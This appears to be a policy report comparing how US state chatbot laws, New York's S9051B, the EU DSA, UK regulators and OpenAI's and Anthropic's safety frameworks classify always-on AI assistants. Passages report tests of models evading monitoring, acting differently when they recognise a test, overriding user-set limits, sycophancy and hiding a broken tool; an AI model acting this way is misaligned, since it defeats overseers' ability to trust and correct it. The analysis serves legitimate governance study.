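In the United States, harm to children prompted much of this legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 13 lawsuits by early 2026, most of them from parents whose children had harmed themselves, or tried to, after conversations with chatbots. The complaints mainly alleged that human-like design made children emotionally dependent and that safety features failed or didn't exist. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

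A chatbot can cause all of these harms without tools. A companion app with the powers of configuration A would get low scores for autonomy and efficacy, yet a lonely teenager might confide in it every night. A law about conversation can protect that teenager, but one that applied only above a certain level of autonomy would not.

### Eleven ways to define a chatbot

In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI governance, was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the definitions in such bills into eleven types. The last column of the table below is a judgement about how each type would apply to the hypothetical assistant that deals with a user's internet bill.

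| Term | What the definition depends on | Example | Does it cover the internet-bill assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Simulates conversation by any automated means | Vermont H 783 | Yes, and perhaps old scripted customer-service tools too |
| Chatbot | Simulates conversation using AI | Nebraska LB 939 | Yes |
| Chatbot | Accepts open-ended input and produces content that nobody wrote in advance | Iowa HSB 611 | Yes |
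| Chatbot | Is open to the public, with many exclusions | Hawaii SB 3001 | Probably, unless an exclusion applies |
| Chatbot | Gives human-like replies, is likely to attract minors and has at least a million monthly users | Utah HB 286 | Only if it is that popular and minors are likely to use it |
| Companion | Can simulate social interaction, however the company markets it | California SB 243 | Possibly, since a general assistant can chat about anything |
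| Companion | Remembers the user, asks unprompted questions and sustains personal dialogue | New York S-3008C | Not A or B, which have no memory; C to E only if they also do the rest |
| Companion | Has a design or marketing aimed at simulating a relationship | The federal GUARD Act | No, unless the company presents it that way |
| Mental health chatbot | Provides therapy that requires a licence | Illinois HB 1806 | No, unless someone uses it to provide therapy |
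| Mental health chatbot | Has counselling or treatment as its intended purpose | Alabama HB 324 | No |
| Mental health chatbot | Talks like a therapist and leads users to believe they are getting treatment | Pennsylvania HB 2100 | No, unless it behaves that way |

The examples from California, Illinois and New York became law in 2025. The others were proposals when Gluck and Fryc compiled their list.

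None of the eleven definitions depends on whether an assistant can send email, spend money or work unattended. The behaviour-based definition in New York's 2025 law comes closest, because it includes remembering the user and speaking first, which always-on assistants typically do. Most bills of this type count unprompted questions only if they are about emotions. According to Gluck and Fryc, bills in Virginia and Tennessee drop the emotional requirement, so an assistant that asks whether it should claim a refund might meet this part of the definition. It would still have to remember the user and sustain a dialogue on personal topics.

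Many bills also exclude tools for customer service, research or office work. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a single chatbot may do several of these jobs and also hold general conversations, and that many bills don't make clear whether its primary purpose determines if it is excluded. This question will almost always arise for a general assistant.

### New York's S9051B

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that one news report gives 1 June instead, and cautions that the governor's approval memo may have changed the date.

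The law applies to any "covered AI companion", which has to meet three conditions:

- it is a generative AI system;
- it has a natural language interface, written or spoken;
- it "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs".

None of these conditions concerns companionship. An earlier version, the New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, used the word "chatbot", which describes the final scope better. Configurations A to E all appear to meet the conditions, since each converses and adapts its replies to what the user has written.

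Bot Mutiny notes that no court or regulator has yet settled whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots. The exemptions suggest that it does, because lawmakers would have had little need to exempt customer-service bots that can't discuss other topics if the definition covered only companions.

Three exemptions cover systems that a company offers solely for a specific purpose. The first is for customer service and information about a business's products. The second is for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". These two apply only if the system can't respond on other topics. The third is for a business's internal use and employee productivity, without that condition.

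This largely resolves the Future of Privacy Forum's question about tools with several uses. A shopping assistant that also chats with customers about their day loses the exemption, even if nearly all its conversations are about shopping.

The law covers a text-only chatbot that can discuss anything, but it would probably exempt an assistant that can discuss only household bills, even if the assistant had standing permission to pay them. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, the exemption depends on generality and ignores autonomy and efficacy. That is reasonable for a law about emotional dependence, because few children will confide in a program that can talk only about bills, but it would make little sense in a law meant to prevent unauthorised payments.

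### What the twelve prohibitions reach

Companies may still offer covered assistants to minors, but without twelve "unsafe" features. The prohibited features include:

- suggesting that the assistant is human, alive or has emotions;
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- giving outputs framed as its personal opinions;
- flattery or sycophancy;
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions;
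- using certain personal information from more than twelve hours earlier or from a previous session;
- encouraging self-harm, secrecy or isolation;
- producing sexually explicit material.

A company may provide these features to New Yorkers only after checking that they are adults, so adults who haven't been checked must also get the restricted version. Users can't pass the check just by stating that they are adults. The company must offer more than one way to check age, including one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of any algorithm trained on it.

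If a 15-year-old in New York uses configuration E, the law forbids the assistant to flatter them, but none of the twelve prohibitions stops it from emailing a stranger or spending the teenager's savings. The attorney general can prohibit more features by regulation, but only ones that simulate companionship or deceive minors, and permission to spend money does neither.

The rule about old information does affect such an assistant, because it covers the user's health and well-being and "matters personal to the user". Configuration C stores a note that the user works from home to help choose an internet plan, and that note could easily count as personal. If it does and the user is a minor, the assistant would have to ignore the note in the next conversation. Similarly, if a teenager asks on Monday evening for a study plan that fits around their counselling, the assistant might not be allowed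 to take the counselling into account when it sends Wednesday's reminder.

The rule may have a gap, because it applies to information "acquired from the user". An assistant that looks up the counselling appointment in the teenager's email each morning gets the information from the email service. A company could argue that the rule doesn't apply, even though the assistant has learned the same fact. The attorney general could reply that the teenager supplied the information by connecting the account.

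The limit also hinders some safety measures. OpenAI's safety summaries, for example, carry warning signs of suicide or violence from one conversation to another. Under the new law, an assistant would apparently have to disregard warning signs from a teenager's earlier conversations. The law contains no exception for safety. The attorney general may make rules to carry it out, but it is unclear whether those rules could permit such summaries.

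There is still a good reason to restrict memory. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, lists user data, personification and emotional engagement among the ways to simulate companionship. A chatbot that remembers a child's quarrel with a friend will seem more like a confidant than one that has to ask again. An exception limited to crisis warnings would keep most of the protection.

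The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that the definition in an earlier version of the bill would cover homework tutors, coding assistants and shopping tools, none of which poses the dangers of a companion. The signed text partly addresses this objection by exempting workplace systems and tools limited to certain purposes and topics. A homework tutor that is still covered could work well without claiming to have feelings.

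Some of the prohibited features are harder to avoid. If a student asks which of two opening sentences is better and the tutor replies "I prefer the second", it may have given a personal opinion. Justine Gluck told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The tutor could avoid this by explaining why the second sentence is clearer. Telling encouragement from flattery will be harder, and because each violation can cost up to $25,000, companies may make their assistants rather cold.

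### Acting without a message from the user

The definition refers to "responses to user inputs", but an always-on assistant may start work at a scheduled time or when a stranger sends an email. On a strict reading, what it then produces isn't a response to user input.

This argument probably fails for a product like dots. The definition describes the whole system and does not require every output to answer a message. A dot meets the condition because it still replies when its user writes to it. The drafters also evidently expected a covered assistant to speak first sometimes, because the list of features prohibits emotional questions that are "unprompted or unsolicited" and opinions that are "prompted or unprompted".

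The law covers background work less clearly, because its prohibitions apply to what happens "at any point during" an interaction between the assistant and its user. Suppose a heartbeat triggers the assistant at three in the morning, and it reads a teenager's messages and saves a note that they seem lonely. Nobody is interacting with the assistant at that moment. If it texts the teenager at breakfast to ask about their loneliness, the text is part of an interaction and contains a prohibited kind of question. If it uses the note only to decide which emails to show first, the law may never apply.

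An agent without a chat window could fall outside the definition. For example, a user might set one up through menus and later receive notifications whenever something happens in their accounts. It is a stretch to describe notifications in December as ongoing responses to a menu choice made in June, although one could call the original settings a user input and each notification a response. A company could try to escape the law by removing the chat window, even if the notifications were as flattering or intrusive as a companion's messages. This risk is mostly theoretical for now, because conversation is a large part of these products' appeal.

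### California's rules

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, applies to systems based on what they can do. According to Gluck and Fryc, it covers systems that can simulate social or relational interaction, regardless of how the company markets them, so a company can't avoid the law just by calling its companion a productivity tool. The law excludes customer-service bots, video-game bots and stand-alone voice assistants, among other services. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that definitions based on conversational ability may also cover general assistants and tutors whose main purpose isn't companionship.

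California's SB 243 imposes lighter duties than New York's S9051B. Companies mainly have to tell users that they are talking to AI and have basic safety procedures, such as giving a crisis line number to someone who expresses suicidal thoughts. Such a procedure helps only after a user shows distress, whereas New York's prohibitions are meant to prevent unhealthy attachment. However, SB 243 lets individuals sue companies, while S9051B gives enforcement to the attorney general and doesn't provide for private lawsuits.

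In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law. According to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), chatbot developers must publish an annual assessment of the risks to children and submit their products to independent audits. Levy reports that they must also show how they tried to remove those risks.

California's two laws and New York's would deal differently with an assistant that keeps changing. Suppose a developer lets a teenager's assistant message other people on its own. New York's list of prohibitions doesn't cover this, and SB 243 has little to do with it. The annual assessment under California's other law might catch it, because assessors can consider dangers to children that nobody foresaw when the law was passed. But a new feature could be in use for months before it is assessed, whereas any New York prohibition that covers it applies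 from the day it is released.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. The DSA's strictest rules are for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reports that no chatbot had received such a designation before.

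The classification depends on what a service does and how many users it has. Under Article 3(j), a search engine lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites". PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) explains that the Commission relied on user figures the companies had declared. OpenAI's figure for the six months to March 2026 was about three and a half times the threshold, so a modest counting error would not change the classification.

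The 159.1 million are users of ChatGPT's search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes them as only "a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU, because the chat interface doesn't necessarily search the web.

From January 2027, OpenAI will have these additional duties:

| Duty | What it involves for ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Examining effects on elections, public health, minors, mental well-being and the variety of the media, among other things |
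| Mitigation | Reducing the risks it finds |
| Independent audit | Having outsiders check its compliance |
| Access for researchers | Giving approved researchers data for studying these risks, and others the data that is publicly accessible on its interface |
| Advertising repository | Publishing a record of the advertisements it shows |

The case for a functional reading is strong where ChatGPT searches. Someone who asks it about an election gets an answer based on pages that the software has selected, ranked and cited. A biased selection affects the reader much as it would in an ordinary search engine, and may have a greater effect if the reader never opens the sources. Publishers can lose visitors in both cases. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data-access rules to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away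 from news sites. The designation lets researchers investigate whether ChatGPT does the same.

Vermeulen and Lemoine had already argued for the search engine label in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access. Since 2024, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT in its transparency reports as subject to the general duties for search engines, and users can make ChatGPT's search function their browser's default. The EU could apply existing law without first defining what a chatbot is.

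However, the label describes only part of what people do with ChatGPT, which the Commission itself calls a "hybrid service". Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets a wrong answer. The error clearly involves ChatGPT's search function if the answer was based on web pages, but the error's legal status is uncertain if the model answered without searching, even though it may do just as much harm.

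The designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. This resembles the treatment of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be included, because Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from the service "and its related systems". The argument is plausible because chat and search share a model and a window, but the Commission would have to adopt it when supervising the service.

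In the example of the invented assistant, A isn't a search engine under the DSA because it can't search the web. B, C, D and E can, so they could all be classed as search engines. Web search didn't raise any of B's agency scores by a whole level. The additions that did raise scores that much, such as sending, buying and standing permissions, don't affect whether the assistant meets the definition of a search engine. Adding one tool can therefore bring the assistant under a body of law that doesn't deal with what it does later.

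It is also unclear whether the definition covers a dot that looks overnight for a cheaper internet plan, because the definition refers to queries that users enter, and the model writes this query while the user is asleep. The Commission could reply that the user set the goal, or treat the dot as a system related to ChatGPT's search. Even then, the assessment concerns systemic risks, so one mistaken payment wouldn't matter, though a fault that caused thousands of them might.

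The same label may first help OpenAI compete with Google and later subject it to some of the same restrictions. Search Engine Journal reports on a July decision based on the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law about powerful technology companies. Under the decision, a chatbot that can search may be eligible to receive search data from Google, provided it counts as a search engine under that law. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that OpenAI might become a "gatekeeper" under that law if it meets the thresholds, which they consider a more demanding test than the one for DSA designation.

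### British regulators and voluntary monitoring

UK regulators have relied on duties that apply whatever a product is called. The DRCF paper of March 2026 describes each member's role. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, under which agents need traceable logs and meaningful human involvement. The Competition and Markets Authority protects consumers and competition. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes, already applies to financial firms that use agents. Ofcom, the communications regulator, considers agents that fall within its existing regimes.

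If configuration E switches its user to a new internet provider, the ICO might ask whether E read more of the inbox than it needed to. The competition authority might ask whether an undisclosed partnership influenced the choice, a danger the DRCF paper raises. Neither authority would first have to decide whether E is a chatbot or an agent. The drawback is that no single authority has to assess the whole product before people start using it.

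The paper described most agents then in use as closely supervised and able to handle only a few steps. By late November, British consumers could use an always-on assistant, Meta's Muse. On 24 November, ICO chief executive Paul Arnold confirmed the launch in the *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Faisal's report that Muse hadn't reached European consumers by early December can therefore be true only of Europe outside the UK.

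Arnold said the ICO had spoken to Meta before the launch about its legal responsibilities, in particular that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. Including the wider public matters because an assistant with access to an inbox also reads messages from people who never agreed to use it. Meta committed to a "voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme" that lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops.

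The ICO issued an almost identical statement about dots on 2 December. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* reports that OpenAI agreed to the same kind of scheme and that the ICO had again reminded the company of its duties before the launch.

Continuing scrutiny suits products that change with use better than a single check before release does. It also began as soon as the products arrived, whereas a new law might have taken years. But as KBY Technologies points out, neither statement includes a start date for the monitoring, how often the companies must report or which problems their reports must cover. Neither company has promised to publish its reports. The ICO hasn't approved either product, so the schemes are evidence that the regulator is paying attention, but not that Muse and dots comply with the law.

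The underlying duties are mandatory even though the schemes are voluntary. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had already persuaded ten AI developers to change how they handle data, which suggests that it can change developers' practices without a new category for agents.

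*UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO asked companies about subjects including security, logging and who counts as an agent's "controller". The responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which will add more detailed rules. In data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the duties. With an always-on assistant, the user sets the goal, the model chooses which messages to read, and the company designs the software that stores them. If a user's friend wants their messages removed from a dot's memory, the decision about who counts as the controller will determine who has to remove them.

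## Developers' capability thresholds and catastrophic risk

AI developers have their own risk classes for catastrophic harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The developer tests a model for these abilities and adds safeguards if it reaches a set threshold. Such policies are voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, including the AI Act, which sets duties for models that pose systemic risk.

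### From a test score to a safeguard

OpenAI first describes how a model could cause severe harm and which ability would make that possible. It then runs automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance the score that counts as a warning sign. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can ask for a deeper study, and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them even during development.

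| Category | High | Critical | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a threat through connected equipment without human intervention | High |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Critical |
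| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Below High |

The scores inform the rating but don't determine it. In one biology test, OpenAI set the warning sign at 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. With this adjustment, Astra passed the warning sign in three of the four tests for the High level. OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy to tell it much, and it rated the model High as a precaution.

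When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not decided which safeguards a Critical model would need, and its rule was to halt further development until it had. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra and was pausing work and slowing the model down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released Astra two days later. According to OpenAI, the pause applied to work that did not yet comply with its new safeguards. OpenAI accepted a rating that slowed its own product, which is some evidence that the thresholds constrain it, although it also decided when the safeguards were good enough.

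### What Anthropic's policy counts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, has four thresholds, which it describes as thresholds of "capability or usage":

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones;
- AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading towards a global catastrophe;
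- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in key fields, including AI itself.

Unlike OpenAI's framework, the list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first version of its policy, in 2023, was stricter. GovAI explains that it committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. The worry about competitors is reasonable, but crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic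 to less than it did before.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold has also become harder. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that the conclusion required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Whether persistence or access has its own threshold

Neither company has a threshold for how long an assistant can run or how many accounts it can reach. OpenAI comes closest with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction. This is a research category, one that OpenAI studies but has not defined High and Critical levels for. One possible response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment when such a model is also High or Critical in another category. *OpenAI rewrote its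 Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only main category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that can work alone for weeks but is poor at hacking might therefore not trigger them.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends partly on a model's access, but not on its persistence. The policy is aimed mainly at AI systems inside AI companies, which could influence how developers train and test later models. One user's inbox is a much smaller asset. A model with access to millions of inboxes might meet the definition's reliance and access requirements, but Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that the model could make a global catastrophe substantially more likely.

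The policies also differ on when a new product calls for a new assessment. OpenAI requires one if "significant new features" make its earlier reports on a model inapplicable. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Releasing a new always-on app, such as Claude Duet, would not by itself require that analysis if the app uses an existing model.

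### ChatGPT agent in July 2025

At launch, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Its earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, provided the best evidence of what the tools contributed. It found that the agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that didn't depend on finding and comparing many sources, and better on tasks that did. On ten questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The comparison favours the agent somewhat because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.

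In cybersecurity, the agent performed about as well as o3 and stayed below the High threshold. It also showed no improvement on AI research tasks. The ability to browse and act therefore mattered most where the necessary knowledge was scattered across publications.

Because of the High rating, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous biology requests. OpenAI also used a fast classifier to find biology content in all the agent's traffic, and a second model to check whether that content was dangerous. The company could ban users who kept asking for dangerous content.

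### How tools enter a capability score

A test measures what a model can achieve in one harness within one time limit. The risk depends on the most that anyone could achieve with the model, using any harness and as much time as they have available, and this cannot be lower than the tested result. A valid score above the threshold is therefore good evidence that the model has crossed it, while a score below the threshold shows only that the model did not reach it in the tested set-up.

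OpenAI accepts this and treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. To get closer to the model's full capability, it tests with the best available harness and, where necessary, a version of the model that rarely refuses.

SecureBio saw the effect of the set-up by accident when, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent's behaviour apparently changed during the tests. The agent had been working through long chains of searches, reasoning and code, but began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. It scored below o3 on the two affected sets of ten questions. Help from the testers can matter even more. In two simulated hacking exercises, neither ChatGPT agent nor o3 succeeded alone or with hints, but both usually succeeded once testers supplied part of the solution as code.

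The tests of Astra show that a short test can miss what a model can do with more time. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised for safety but gave no advice. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. That success was against a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

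Irregular, a security company, tested Astra without public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because both the targets and the tools differed. But a developer that relied only on Irregular's tests might have given Astra a lower rating.

Tools don't always raise a score. When OpenAI asked ChatGPT agent to reproduce published AI research, browsing made no visible difference, even though the papers' code was online. Tools can also raise a score misleadingly if the model looks up an answer it was supposed to work out. OpenAI retired one protein test partly because some interim models had inferred the number of correct answers from the name of a software setting.

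### The ratings that dots took over

When OpenAI launched dots in September 2026, it gave them the same ratings as Astra, the model inside them: High for biological and chemical risk and Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's appendix on dots cites Astra's tests and reports no new measurements of dangerous ability. The lack of new tests matters little for cybersecurity, because Critical is the highest rating, but it makes the biology rating harder to justify. Although Astra scored below the warning threshold in all four current biology tests for the Critical level, those tests did not measure what it could do with months of stored results from a user's project.

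OpenAI did add tests of how persistence affects behaviour. Besides the alignment and injection tests described earlier, it examined whether persistence made the model better at avoiding monitoring. Astra avoided monitoring about as well with a simulated time budget of 30 minutes as without one. This result is reassuring but limited, because a dot may work on a goal for weeks.

OpenAI also checked whether its safeguards against misuse worked equally well in the dots harness and in Codex. The test used cybersecurity tasks, including some that OpenAI reserves for vetted customers.

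| Activity | Blocked in Codex | Blocked in dots |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit development and red-teaming (simulated attacks to test security) | 92% | 92% |
| High-risk cyber activity | 85% | 87.5% |

The two percentages for high-risk activity could come from a test with as few as 40 cases, where the gap would be a single case. They support reusing the same safeguards but don't show that dots are safer. In both harnesses, more than one in ten high-risk cases got past the block. Account bans and the model's own refusals might stop some of these, but the test did not measure that.

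### Three routes to large-scale harm

An assistant could contribute to a catastrophe if a person misuses it, if it pursues goals nobody intended, or if one fault affects millions of users. Tools, memory and continuous operation add to each of these risks in a different way.

| Route | Tools add | Memory adds | Continuous operation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a person | Specialist information and the means to carry out steps | A record of what worked and what failed in a long project | Hours or days of work without direction |
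| Unintended ends | Accounts and systems that the assistant could damage | A way for a mistaken aim to reach later tasks | More occasions to act while nobody is watching |
| One fault across many users | A wrong answer can become a wrong action | Effects that remain after the developer fixes the model | Many accounts can act before anyone reports a problem |

### Misuse by a person

OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to keep questioning a model for weeks or months. An assistant's memory would save that person effort, but it could also help expose the plan, just as it can help the assistant notice other warning signs.

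The evidence is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in current software, though under supervision in a laboratory. The biology tests are more indirect, and many consist of questions about laboratory problems. Seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent in 2025 thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months. OpenAI's disaster scenarios, such as an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars, are projections.

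A ready-made, always-on assistant helps a skilled attacker less than it helps someone who can't write their own harness. Astra did its 41 hours of work on the browser in the Codex harness, and a skilled attacker could write a similar one.

### An assistant pursuing unintended ends

An assistant doesn't need human-like desires to pursue a goal that nobody chose. For example, it might put finishing a task ahead of the limits its user set. Dots sometimes did this in OpenAI's tests, mostly in minor ways. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable, partly because the model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

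Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk, which is a projection, as AI sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. It expects this to become possible first inside major AI companies. An assistant that manages a household's bills has far less opportunity for such sabotage.

Access and persistence matter more for misalignment than for misuse. OpenAI lists several arguments a developer could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including that the model "lacks access to output channels or mechanisms to persist sufficiently" to carry it out. A developer could make this argument for configuration A, leaving aside what users do with its answers. The argument is much harder to make for a dot, which has output channels and can persist. Permissions still limit what a dot can do, but its safety depends more on the model's alignment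 and on monitoring.

OpenAI therefore monitors all of Astra's tool use in its products for signs of misalignment. Although Astra's behaviour improved, OpenAI found the model's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so more powerful products depend on a less reliable safeguard.

### One fault repeated across millions of users

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic. This was a mild example of a shared fault, because one change altered the replies many people received. Always-on assistants could also share faults in the actions they take.

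Suppose N = 1,000,000 people use an assistant, and each has a probability p = 1/10,000 of suffering a serious error on any given day. The average is Np = 100 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)), or about 10, so there will almost never be more than 150 in a day. If a single cause affects every user at once, the average is still 100, but the standard deviation is N√(p(1 − p)), or about 10,000. The assistant then fails all million users on an average of one day in 10,000, and none on the other days. Banks and support staff who can handle a hundred errors a day would be overwhelmed by a million. Real faults will mostly lie between these extremes.

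A search outage is one possible shared cause. OpenAI tested models on tasks that needed search while the search tool was broken. GPT-5.6 Sol's final answer did not mention the problem in 77.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% to 3.3% for Astra, depending on its time and reasoning budgets. If search had failed for everyone using Sol, a large share of those who needed it might have received unsupported answers without warning. An assistant with standing permissions could act on such an answer before its user had a chance to check it.

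A shared model also makes repair easier, because the developer can withdraw a faulty update for everyone. Withdrawing it would not recover money the assistants had sent, and false notes might remain in the memories they store for users. Releasing a feature to a small group first, as OpenAI did with dots, limits the number of people affected if a fault appears early.

A catastrophe of this kind is also a projection, and none of OpenAI's main categories covers it. If a fault cost ten million users $100 each, they would lose $1 billion in total. That would be a major scandal, but the loss would be a small fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

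### Does the product form add little?

One could argue that catastrophic risk depends mainly on the model's capability, and that it matters little whether a company sells the model as a chatbot or an always-on assistant. Developers already test models with powerful tools, so a rating may cover less powerful products in advance. OpenAI's misuse safeguards worked about equally well in two harnesses. A determined person can also supply the tools that a product lacks, and even with configuration A, they can run code the model writes and paste in the results.

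Relaying tool calls by hand is slow. If an attack needed 10,000 calls and a person took 30 seconds to relay each one, the relaying would take 83 hours. A short program could relay them instead if the developer let outside software call the model. Removing tools from a chat product therefore gives little protection against a skilled attacker who can get the same model in another form. It gives more protection against people without those skills, and results on SecureBio's literature questions suggest that ready-made tools can make a difference for them.

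The argument is weaker for unintended ends, because the damage depends on what the assistant can access and how long it runs unobserved. More capability can reduce some of the danger, as Astra's results on the broken search tool suggest. The argument fails for a fault shared by many users. A mediocre model with standing permission to pay bills could send a million wrong payments overnight, but even a model rated Critical couldn't send any if it can only answer questions.

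## Proposals for classifying assistants by what they can do

Giving an assistant permission to pay bills doesn't change its model's capability rating, and usually doesn't change its class under the AI Act. Researchers and regulators have proposed classifications that would reflect such a change. Some assign points to an assistant's powers, while others classify each action separately or forbid certain combinations of powers. Another proposal would classify AI systems by the relationships people form with them.

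### Scoring an assistant's powers

An assessor using the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* picks one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels and gives the agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve dimensions. The table shows what earns 3 points and gives scores for the invented assistant that deals with an internet bill. Liu, Saxena and Asthana wrote ARC's definitions for company systems, so the assistant's scores are judgements.

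| Dimension | What earns 3 points | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Nobody oversees it in real time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for a whole enterprise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Action authority | Full authority to carry out transactions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| System reach | Access to third-party systems | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
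| Blast radius | Harm across an enterprise or to the public | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Effects that are permanent or spread | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Control authority | Command of many other agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or highly valuable data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Harm from combining facts across sessions | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
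| Data egress | Several tools or outside routes for data to leave | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 29 |

An agent is in Tier 3 (high risk) if any of its scores is 3 or it is at autonomy level 5. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and in Tier 1 only if every score is 1. This puts A in Tier 2 and B to E in Tier 3. ARC recommends basic controls such as documentation and audit logs for Tier 1, and measures such as a kill switch for Tier 2. For Tier 3, it recommends outside validation and continuous monitoring. Tier 3 agents may also need approval from the company's board.

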